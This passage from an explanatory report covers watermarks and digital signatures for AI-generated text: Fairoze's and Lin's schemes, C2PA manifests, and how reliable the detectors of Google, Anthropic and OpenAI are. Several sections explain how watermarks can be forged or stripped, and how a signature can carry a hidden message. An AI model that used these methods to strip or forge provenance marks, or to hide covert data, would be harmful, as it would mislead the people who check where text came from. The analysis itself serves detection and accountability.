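| Form of the result | Yes or no | A score, which the company compares with a threshold |
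| Risk of a false positive | Negligible unless somebody steals the private key | About 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts at a $z$ of 4, and more if somebody forges the mark |
| Effect of one changed word | The check fails | Usually a slightly lower score |
| Who can check | Anyone | The key holder, or people who may use the key holder's detector |
| Who can make one | The holder of the private key | Anyone who has the key for checking |

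Anthropic uses both digital signatures and watermarks. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can use a free tool to check the signed notes that Claude attaches to files. The detector for Claude's text watermark is in private preview, available only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output.

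A watermark's tolerance of edits also makes its result less specific. Anthropic says its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A signature on the finished text wouldn't make that distinction either, but it would identify the exact text the company's system produced.

### Disputes before a third party

Suppose a newspaper prints false medical advice and says that a company's chatbot wrote it. The company runs its private detector and reports that the passage has no watermark. The newspaper can't check the result, and the company has an obvious interest in it.

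The company could also incriminate a student by convincing a court that an unmarked essay is watermarked. An unmarked essay passes the green-list test under about 3 in 100,000 randomly chosen keys. The company could therefore try random keys until one works, which would take about 33,000 attempts, and present it as the real key. To rule this out, the company can publish a hash of its real key in advance. A court can then check that the key the company hands over has the same hash.

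The court still needs the key to check the mark. But anyone with the key can recompute the green lists and write text full of green words, so the experts on both sides could now put the company's mark on any text. This doesn't affect an essay already in evidence, but the mark on later texts proves less because more people could have added it. If the company published the key to settle the dispute, anyone could make the mark, and it would no longer be evidence of anything.

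Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem for signatures. In 1989 David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen designed a signature that outsiders can check only with the signer's help. A dishonest signer could refuse to help or claim that a genuine signature was false, so the design includes a second procedure in which the signer proves that a false signature is false. A signer who can't complete that procedure can't credibly disown the signature. A private watermark detector returns an answer without any such proof, so outsiders can't tell whether the company ran it honestly.

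An ordinary digital signature is a simpler way for a company to vouch for medical advice. Only the company should have the private key, so a valid signature commits it to the advice, and a newspaper can check the signature without asking anybody. The signature does not prove that the company's model wrote the advice, because the company, or a thief with the private key, could sign any text.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a public mark would also let a company refute a false accusation, since the company should not have to answer for text that doesn't carry its mark. This defence is weak if the mark is easy to destroy. Changing one letter invalidates a digital signature, so text without a valid signature may still be the chatbot's work.

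### A signature hidden in the text

A signature that travels beside a text is easy to lose, so Fairoze and colleagues hide it in the text itself. The model first writes a short opening normally. The program hashes the opening, signs the hash and adds redundancy with an error-correcting code. Redundant bits have a visible pattern, so it combines them with a random-looking pad derived from the opening. It then hides the result with the hash-based scheme that Alice used for her letters, redrawing each later stretch of text until its hash gives the right bits.

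Anyone with the public key can reverse these steps. The detector takes a possible opening, hashes the stretches that follow it, removes the pad, corrects the errors and checks the signature. If the check fails, it tries the next possible opening.

The error correction is for places where the model has almost no choice of next word. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Cretaceous period in which "Tyrannosaurus" is almost certain to be followed by "Rex". If "Rex" produces the wrong bit, redrawing might never fix it, so the program stops after a set number of attempts, keeps the best candidate and leaves the wrong bit for the error-correcting code to repair. In the experiments the code could repair two such errors, which raised the hidden data from 328 bits to 360.

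Hiding the signature's 328 bits took about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) when each stretch had 16 characters, and about 2,000 tokens when it had 32. A statistical watermark can be detectable in about 200 tokens, and the evidence for it grows with each additional token. The signature provides no proof until the text holds all 328 bits.

Hiding more bits in each stretch would shorten the text but slow generation. A stretch that must encode two particular bits takes four drafts on average, and one that must encode four takes sixteen. Going from two bits to four would therefore halve the number of stretches but double the total number of drafts.

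The length of the signature sets a lower limit on the length of the text. On a model that averages 0.8 bits of entropy per token, a 328-bit signature needs at least 410 tokens, whatever the method. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, put the standard ECDSA signature at 512 bits or more and the older RSA signature at 3,072 or more, which would need at least 640 and 3,840 tokens. Fairoze and colleagues don't expect signatures to become much shorter in the foreseeable future.

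The watermark did not noticeably reduce the quality of the text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 250 passages per setting on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages for marked and unmarked text all fell between 27 and 40, with no significant difference. This fits the proof that nobody without the public key can efficiently tell the two apart if every stretch of text has enough entropy.

The guarantee against forgery is narrow because the signature covers only the opening. The theorem shows only that a flagged text shares a run of words as long as that opening with a genuine answer. In the experiments the opening was as short as 16 or 32 characters. A forger could copy those characters and their signature, then have another model write a completely different continuation, redrawing each stretch until it hashed to the right bits. The hash functions are public, so the forger would need no secret key. Signing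 a longer opening would protect more of the answer, but the part that carries the signature would still be unprotected.

The guarantee against removal is also limited. If a company repeats the whole arrangement throughout a long answer, a copied passage is certain to be flagged if it contains one complete opening with its signature. To be sure of containing one, the passage must be about twice as long as the arrangement, which means at least 2,000 consecutive unchanged tokens.

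### Two blocks

Lin and colleagues use a simpler version with two blocks of text to explain why such schemes are fragile. The model writes block 1 normally. The program signs block 1 and hides the signature in block 2, using steganography that survives small edits. To check a text, the detector extracts a signature from block 2 and tests it against block 1.

Suppose block 1 contains "The soup today was cold" and a student changes "cold" to "chilly". Block 2 is intact, so the detector correctly extracts the company's signature. But the company signed the original block 1, and the check fails. If the student changes a word in block 2 instead, the steganography repairs the damage and the check succeeds. The robustness of the hiding method is therefore wasted, because changing even one bit of block 1 invalidates the signature it protects.

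Simply loosening the check may lead to a contradiction, which *Two Halves Make a Whole* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes for public watermarks. Suppose a designer promises that the detector will flag any text with at least 50 consecutive words from a genuine answer. The designer also promises that every flagged text has at least 100 such words, so a flagged text with fewer counts as a forgery. If an editor submits a text with 75, flagging it breaks the second promise and not flagging it breaks the first.

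Fan and colleagues measure changes by edit distance and prove that, under their definitions, a single public mark with yes-or-no detection cannot be both robust and sound. They avoid the problem by putting two public marks in the same text, one that survives editing and one that is hard to forge. Feng and colleagues similarly combine a robust signal with a fragile one. In Fan and colleagues' tests on a small model, the two marks reduced the quality of the text only slightly.

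### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Lin and colleagues use a single mark and apply the same closeness rule to both guarantees, so that one or the other covers every text. This requires a robust signature, which remains valid for texts close to the signed one and for no others.

The robust signature consists of a property-preserving hash and a standard digital signature on that hash. Comparing ordinary hashes shows only whether two texts are identical, but comparing property-preserving hashes also shows whether the texts are close. The program hashes block 1 and signs the hash with any standard signature scheme that meets a slightly stricter definition of security. The detector first checks the standard signature, then hashes the disputed block and compares the result with the signed hash.

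A seven-bit example shows how a hash can reveal that two blocks are nearly the same. The program numbers the positions from 1 to 7 in binary and combines the numbers of all positions that hold a 1 by XOR, which adds binary digits without carrying. For the block 1011001, the positions are 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the result is 1. The program signs this number together with an ordinary hash of the block. If somebody then changes the sixth bit, the block becomes 1011011 and the same calculation gives 7. The detector computes 1 XOR 7, which is 6, the position that changed. It changes the sixth bit back, computes the ordinary hash of the result and finds that it matches the signed one.

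If someone changes two or more bits, this repair produces the wrong block, the ordinary hash doesn't match and the detector rejects the text. Practical constructions also combine an error-correcting code with an ordinary hash, but they tolerate changes to a fixed share of a long block.

A forger has two ways to attack a robust signature. One is to forge a signature on a hash the company never signed, which would break the standard signature scheme. The other is to reuse a genuine signature with a text that is far from the original, which would break the property-preserving hash, because the two hashes would have to look close when the texts are not. Lin and colleagues show that the robust signature is secure if both the standard signature scheme and the hash are secure.

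The repair also gives the detector the original text, which it can show to a reader who has to judge whether a change matters.

To mark a long answer, the program hides in each block the robust signature of the block before it. The main theorem says that this gives a robust and unforgeable watermark for any closeness rule if there are

- a steganographic scheme for the model that survives the changes the rule allows, and
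- a digital signature that tolerates the same changes.

The rule then applies block by block, so a passage counts as close to an answer if its blocks are close, in order, to consecutive blocks of that answer. If the signature can recover the original text, so can the watermark. The protection against forgery doesn't depend on the model's entropy, whereas with a pseudorandom code alone, errors in low-entropy text may let the detector flag something far from every genuine answer.

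The detector is certain to flag a passage of $r$ blocks only if all $r$ are close to the original. But when it flags one, the theorem guarantees only that the first $r-1$ are close. The last block has to carry the signature of the block before it, but has no signature of its own. So half of a flagged two-block passage may be somebody else's writing, or a tenth of a ten-block passage. The company could require longer chains, but the detector would then miss shorter copied passages.

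Lin and colleagues have a construction only for substitutions, which change some bits but keep the text's length. Suppose a forger inserts "not" near the start of a block. This shifts every later bit in the block, so the block no longer counts as close to the original. The detector can still flag the answer and recover other parts of it, because it tries every starting point. But it can't recover the original text of the altered block, or of the one before it, whose signature was in the altered block. Lin and colleagues believe that signatures for insertions and deletions are within reach.

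Publicly checkable marks would be more useful to a court than private ones, but they are also easier to destroy. When the detection key is secret, the watermark tolerates substitutions in a fixed share of the bits. The public version uses the hiding method of Fairoze and colleagues, and the share it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the blocks grow. Each signature also has to include a hash whose length is a fixed fraction of the block, which leaves less room in text with little entropy. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

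### When the measure of similarity is wrong

A natural alternative is to use a neural network to measure similarity. Fairoze and colleagues prove in a 2025 paper on images that this could work in principle. The program computes an embedding of the image, a list of numbers that should be nearly the same for images that look alike. It signs the embedding and hides the embedding and signature in the picture. The detector extracts them, checks the signature, and compares the extracted embedding with one computed from the disputed picture.

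The proof assumes that nobody can find two different images with similar embeddings, and the researchers tested that assumption on several leading models. They used pairs of images, some showing the same picture before and after heavy editing and others showing different pictures. They measured the chance that a model gives a matching pair a higher similarity score than a non-matching one, so 0.5 is guessing. One of the best models scored 0.986. When the researchers changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 to mislead the model, its score fell to 0.057, meaning it almost always scored non-matching pairs higher than matching ones.

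A public detector makes this attack possible because it gives the attacker the embedding model needed to find the right changes. Apple had the same problem in 2021, when it put a model for recognising images of child abuse on users' devices and researchers soon produced false matches. Better-performing models were slightly harder to fool, which gives Fairoze and colleagues some hope for later ones, but an attacker could efficiently break every model they tested.

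Lin and colleagues answer that the weakness is in the neural network, not in signing something that tolerates change. A property-preserving hash lets the detector count the bits that differ between the original texts themselves. Its security proof also holds against an attacker who knows the hash function and looks for pairs of texts that would make it give a wrong result.

This removes the attack but leaves open what should count as similar. Counting changed bits is exact, which leaves an attacker no errors to exploit, but it measures similarity much more crudely than a reader would. The problem is worse for images, where the number of changed bits has little to do with what people see. Lin and colleagues mention a hash for ordinary geometric distance between images, but it rests on a new assumption and may not yet be practical.

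### Signed metadata

The signatures already in wide use are not hidden in the content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed records of where a file came from. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes such a record, called a manifest, which contains statements about the file, such as which program made it, and a signature over those statements. A hash ties the manifest to the exact file.

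A manifest is as hard to forge as its signature, and anyone can check it, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots as things that can strip or break it. The problem is worst for text, because people often copy it from one program to another. If someone pastes a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email, the manifest is not copied with it.

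C2PA has tried to fix this by hiding the manifest among the characters of the text. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that the scheme uses 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. A 2,000-byte manifest becomes 2,000 of these characters, which survive copying and pasting. They wrote the paper for the committee behind Unicode, and they object that the scheme breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. The committee also thinks such information should be stored in file formats, partly because invisible characters can disrupt searching and text display.

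Although the manifest can survive copying, the hash no longer matches if somebody corrects a spelling mistake or copies only half the text. A program that deletes invisible characters removes the manifest without changing a word.

OpenAI attaches C2PA manifests to its images and also watermarks them. The manifest gives detailed information, and the watermark may survive a screenshot that destroys the manifest. C2PA's members have also considered using a watermark to find a lost manifest. The C2PA guidance allows an external repository of manifests for formats such as plain text. If a text's watermark carried the number of its record there, a reader could look up the signed original and compare the two. The reader would see an added "not", but only if the company had kept the original, which raises the privacy problem Aaronson saw in storing everything a model writes. The reader would always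 have to compare the texts, because a forger could copy the watermark into another text and make the wrong record appear.

A valid manifest does not make the content true. A company can sign false medical advice, and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. C2PA describes the statements in a manifest as "trust signals" that help a person judge the content.

### A message hidden inside a signature

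A digital signature can be hidden in text, and it can also carry hidden text itself, through what Simmons called a subliminal channel. In an annotated bibliography, Anderson and Petitcolas summarise his account of finding such a channel in 1978, in the arms-control plan that led him to the prisoners' problem. Sensors in American missile silos would send messages encrypted first with a Russian algorithm and then with an American one. Simmons noticed that if the Russians chose Rabin encryption, each message would have two valid encrypted forms. The choice between them could leak one bit, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,024.

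Some signature schemes give the signer the same kind of freedom on a larger scale. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American government standard from the 1990s, uses a fresh random number $k$ for every signature. A signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$. The number $r$ depends only on $k$ and public values, and

$$s=k^{-1}\,(H(m)+x\,r)\bmod q$$

where $H(m)$ is the hash of the message, $x$ is the private key and $q$ is a public prime. Different values of $k$ give different signatures on the same message, and all of them are valid.

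Alice can use her encrypted escape plan as $k$. She signs an innocent letter about the soup, and the warden checks the signature with her public key and finds it genuine. If Bob knows Alice's private key, he can rearrange the formula and recover the plan:

$$k=s^{-1}\,(H(m)+x\,r)\bmod q$$

In the original standard, $q$ had 160 bits, so each signature could carry nearly 160 bits. Alice must encrypt the plan, because if she used plain words, the warden could guess them, confirm the guess from $r$ and then calculate her private key.

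This channel has the same drawback as a shared watermark key, because Bob can sign letters in Alice's name. Alice can avoid this by keeping her private key secret from Bob and hiding fewer bits in each signature. She signs the letter with one random $k$ after another until a function of $r$ and a different key that she shares with Bob gives the bits she wants to send. One bit takes two attempts on average, and ten bits take about a thousand.

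Authentication tags can also carry a hidden message, but the bits used for it no longer protect against forgery, as Simmons showed in the paper that introduced the prisoners' problem. If a tag has 32 bits and Alice uses 10 of them for a hidden message, only 22 are left for authentication. The warden's chance of guessing a valid tag rises from about 1 in 4 billion to 1 in 4 million.

A company could sign the opening of a chatbot's answer with DSA, hide the signature in the rest of the answer, and choose $k$ so that the signature also contained an encrypted user number. A reader with the public key could confirm that the company had signed the opening, but could not detect the user number. Fairoze and colleagues use BLS signatures, which allow only one valid signature for each message and so have no $k$ to choose. Even with BLS, the company could regenerate the opening until its signature contained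 the bits it wanted.

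## What a detector's answer establishes

When a watermark detector flags a text, a teacher may have to judge whether a student cheated, or an editor whether a contributor did the work. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use watermarks. OpenAI has published detection rates, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have explained what a result does and doesn't mean. This information shows how far a detector's answer can support such decisions.

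### The marks in use

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini products with SynthID-Text since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google evaluated nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference in user feedback between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

Anthropic uses its version of the method in every Claude model it has launched since 2 August 2026, including when customers use those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users can't turn the mark off. It applies worldwide because, according to Anthropic, the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic has been adding older models in waves. On 16 November it added Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, according to New University, a campus newspaper at the University of California, Irvine.

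OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 and said it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can switch it on in any country, but only for some models. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI did not name those models or say what makes ChatGPT text eligible.

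The companies are responding to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way so that others can detect them as AI-generated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has now passed. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

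The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act sets no measurable threshold for any of these. Desmarais is therefore unsure whether textGrain meets the rules. About 190 organisations have signed the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods meet Article 50. The Code commits signatories to provide detectors, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how they should set the error rate, who should audit them or how one interface could check every company's mark.

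A separate rule requires anyone who publishes certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest to tell readers that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can lawfully print a marked article without a label, so a detector's hit on that article wouldn't show that the newspaper had broken the rule.

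### What the companies say a hit means

Anthropic says a detected mark indicates that Claude may have generated or processed the content, and that the result is "not fully conclusive". A person may have written the original and used Claude to proofread, translate or summarise it. Someone may also have shortened the text afterwards or combined it with other writing.

According to Fan Xiaoli's report, OpenAI says its mark can't establish how much a person contributed to a text, who owns the text or is legally responsible for it, which account produced it, or whether its claims are true. Anthropic also says that its mark doesn't identify the user or change who owns a text.

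Axios warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up with watermarked documents. The risk is much greater for translation than for cleanup, because the model chooses every word of a translation.

Suppose one student writes an essay in Polish and has a chatbot translate it into English. Another asks the chatbot for an argument and writes it up without looking at the chatbot's wording. The detector will probably flag the first essay and miss the second, so a school that cares about where the ideas came from would suspect the wrong student. OpenAI gave a related reason for withholding its earlier watermark in 2024. It worried that detection would most affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing.

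A detector's score can't measure how much of a text the model wrote. In the green-list test, the average score is proportional to the share of words the model chose and to the square root of the text's length, so a 200-token text written entirely by the model scores about the same as an 800-token text in which the model chose half the words. Knowing the length isn't enough to work out the model's share, because the score also depends on entropy. The 800-token text might have that score because a person wrote half of it, or because the model wrote all of it on a subject that leaves little choice of words.

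Outsiders can't check a company's promise that its watermark doesn't identify users. The published version of SynthID-Text has no payload, but a company could still give each customer a separate key. Nemecek and colleagues say that no outside test could distinguish separate keys from a single shared key, so the public has to trust the company or wait for an independent audit of its keys.

### How often a hit is right

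OpenAI set its detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages. At that setting, the detector flagged about 95% of marked 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. The probability that a flagged passage is marked depends on these rates and on what share of the texts being checked carry the mark, so it is not simply 99% or 95%.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens and 10% of them are marked. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 marked essays and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones. A flagged essay is therefore marked with a probability of

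$$\frac{950}{950+90}\approx 91\%$$

If only 1% of 10,000 essays are marked, the detector flags 95 of the 100 marked essays and 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones. Only about 49% of the flagged essays are then marked, although the detector's error rates have not changed.

The table extends this calculation to other cases. The last column uses the 17% detection rate that OpenAI measured after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words.

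| Share of checked texts that carry the mark | 400 tokens, unedited | 200 tokens, unedited | 400 tokens, a quarter of the words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 91% | 90% | 65% |
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 7% | 2% |

Editing makes a hit less reliable because the detector finds fewer marked texts but flags just as many unmarked ones.

The share that matters is the share of texts with this company's mark, which may be much smaller than the share that AI wrote. In an American classroom, half the students might use ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT text in the United States by default. If one essay in a thousand carried textGrain's mark, a hit would be right about 9% of the time. (Some of the false hits would fall on essays that ChatGPT had written without a mark, so the accusation would be right by accident.)

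The chance of a false positive also grows when one person is checked several times. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate, a student who hands in ten unmarked essays has about a 10% chance of having at least one flagged. A teacher who runs one essay through three companies' detectors, each with that rate, raises the risk of a false accusation to about 3%. Nemecek and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI cited the number of false positives at scale as a reason to hold back its watermark.

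Testing a second essay by the same student adds evidence, but running the first through the same detector again doesn't, because the detector computes the same score. Suppose 1% of students use a watermarked chatbot for all their essays and the rest never do. If the detector flags one 400-token essay, the probability that the student uses the chatbot is 49%. If it also flags a second essay of that length, the probability rises to about 99%. This assumes that the two essays don't share long passages, which could cause the same false hit twice.

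A company can also make a hit more reliable by setting a stricter threshold. Assuming textGrain's scores follow a bell curve, if OpenAI flagged only 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages instead of 1 in 100, the detector would find about 49% of marked 400-token passages instead of 95%. If 1% of the texts were marked, more than 99% of hits would then be correct. A university that punishes students based on a hit should want the stricter setting, even though it would miss about half the marked essays. A company that wants to keep AI text out of its training data can accept the looser setting, because losing 1% of the human writing does it little harm.

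These results leave out forgers and depend on the 1% and 95% being correct. Both figures come from OpenAI. The 1% is a target rather than a rate measured in everyday use, and the 95% applies to psychology answers. OpenAI says the detector does substantially worse on mathematics, and Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports the same for cooking recipes. The false-positive rate also applies only to text with no mark. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited, which may be the most common kind in an office. They also found that no company has disclosed how it calibrated the detector for its own products.

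Anthropic and Google have not published comparable figures for their own detectors. The closest outside evidence is an experiment by Nemecek and colleagues on the open-source version of SynthID-Text. They had two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, answer 500 questions with and without the watermark, and set the detector to flag 1% of the unmarked answers. It found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages for both models and in 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. At the 200-token rate, about 81% of flagged passages would be marked if 10% of the texts checked were marked, but only about 28% would be if 1% were. The experiment used a simple detector that averages the evidence from each token, although Google also distributes a trained one. The results can't show how well the detectors for Gemini and Claude work, since only the companies know how they configured them.

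Google's released detector partly allows for this uncertainty by using two thresholds to classify text as watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain.

### Why a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text

A miss can be strong evidence that a text doesn't carry a particular mark, provided the text is long and unedited. When 10% of 400-token essays are marked and the detector finds 95% of the marks, a miss lowers the probability that an essay is marked from 10% to about 0.6%. If synonyms have replaced a tenth of the words, detection falls to 66%, and a miss lowers the probability only to 3.7%. After changes to a quarter of the words, the detector misses 830 of the 1,000 marked essays and correctly passes 8,910 of the 9,000 others. The probability that a passed essay is marked is

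$$\frac{830}{830+8910}\approx 8.5\%$$

which is hardly lower than the 10% the university started with. A teacher usually doesn't know how much editing a student has done, and a student who wants to avoid detection has the most reason to edit.

Even a reliable negative result rules out only one company's mark. Each company uses its own key, so OpenAI's detector can't find Claude's mark, and Anthropic's can't find textGrain. Somebody who runs an open model on their own computer controls the program that samples the tokens, so they can leave the mark out.

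Suppose 1,000 essays include 100 from a model that watermarks its text, 300 from other models and 600 by people. The detector finds no watermark in 5 of the 100, 297 of the 300 and 594 of the 600. Of these 896 essays, 302 came from an AI, or about 34%, compared with 40% of the original 1,000. A negative result therefore barely changes the probability that an AI wrote an essay, even though the detector misses only 5% of watermarked essays.

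Anthropic says its detector might also find nothing in Claude's text if the model produced the text before Anthropic started marking that model's output, if the passage is too short, or if the text came through a product that doesn't support the mark.

Watermarks are particularly hard to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues had their two models answer 364 programming problems with and without the mark. A marked answer scored higher than an unmarked one 55% of the time for one model and 57% for the other, compared with 78% and 82% for prose. Guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark, so no detector could tell them apart. Most programs were also short, and with one of the models fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

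The company might also turn the mark off where the model has little choice, to avoid harming code. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the mark where the text has to be exact. But no company, including Anthropic, has disclosed a threshold or said what share of its text falls below one. Without those numbers, when a detector finds no mark in a program or a table of figures, an outsider can't tell whether the mark was weak, destroyed or never there.

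### Who may run the test

Anthropic's text detector is open only to eligible organisations, including schools. OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector from researchers and expert organisations and decides them case by case, though its tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation.

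One reason for the companies to keep text detectors restricted is that attackers could use an open detector to help them remove or forge watermarks. Milis and colleagues found, however, that the added danger is mainly forgery, and that it comes mostly from detectors that show scores.

The other reason is that people may misread the result. OpenAI cited "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" when it kept the detector off the public web. The base-rate calculation supports this concern. A parent or manager who gets a positive result from a website is likely to take it as proof, and the site's operator can't know how common marked text is among the texts visitors check.

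But restricting the detector doesn't prevent such mistakes by the people who have access to it. A school may be able to get Anthropic's detector when a student it accuses can't. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that it could be a problem if accused people can't replicate the result or otherwise test the detector. He thinks courts could still use watermark results if experts present them carefully, but that they should demand independent evidence of the detector's accuracy. He considers it misleading to present a hit as a finding that "this person used AI". If a defendant asks for the algorithm, Cole expects companies to resist by claiming trade secrets.

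Nemecek and colleagues make a similar objection. The company that built the watermark also sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and handles disputes about its results, so anyone who thinks the detector is wrong can challenge it only through that company.

An independent expert could test a detector's accuracy without seeing the key by submitting a disputed essay together with a thousand essays from 2019, before these marks existed. If the detector flags around ten of the old essays, its false-positive rate is close to the 1% that the company promised, but forty would be far too many. The expert should choose old essays of about the same length and on the same subject as the disputed one, since many essays on that subject may quote the same textbook or poem. The expert should also not tell the company which essay is in dispute. This test doesn't show whether the disputed essay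 is a false positive, but it gives a court the independent evidence of accuracy that Cole asks for.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that companies release scores and error rates to outsiders, let accredited auditors inspect their keys, and let accused people dispute a result without relying on the company alone. OpenAI plans to publish textGrain's code. Researchers could then measure the method's error rates with their own keys, but they would still have to trust OpenAI about the detector it actually runs.

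A hit can be a good reason to look at a student's drafts or to ask how the student reached a conclusion, and Fan Xiaoli recommends using hits only as leads for human review. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard told New University that the watermark is useless until it dependably indicates that something is AI. That is too strong for hits used as leads, but it is more convincing when a decision rests on the detector alone, since an accused student can't easily disprove a false hit.

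### A hidden message that decodes

When Bob decodes a letter from Alice, he learns much more than a company learns from a watermark detector's hit. He can read the message, such as "midnight, east gate". If it comes with a valid 32-bit authentication tag, he also knows that it almost certainly came from Alice, the only other person with the key.

How often Alice sends messages hardly affects Bob's confidence. Suppose only one letter in a million contains a hidden message. A letter without one has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of producing a valid tag by accident, so more than 99.9% of the letters that pass the check contain a message. If one text in a million were watermarked, a detector with OpenAI's 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 texts for each one that was actually marked.

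Bob learns less from a letter that doesn't decode. Alice may have had nothing to say, or the warden may have reworded the letter and destroyed the message. If she and Bob agreed that she would send a hidden message every Monday, a Monday letter that doesn't decode suggests something went wrong.

The prison governor learns nothing from the letter, which looks to him like a few lines about soup. Bob could give him the key and show him how to decode the letter, but that might not convince him, because when the pad is as long as the message, Bob can make any letter decode to anything he likes by choosing the pad afterwards. Suppose the letter's sentences hash to 0110 and Alice encrypted her message by adding a pad of four secret bits. The message is 0101 if Bob says the pad was 0011, and 1010 if he says it was 1100. Bob could prevent this objection by giving the governor a sealed copy of the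 pad before the letter arrived, but then the governor would know that Bob and Alice were planning to send hidden messages.
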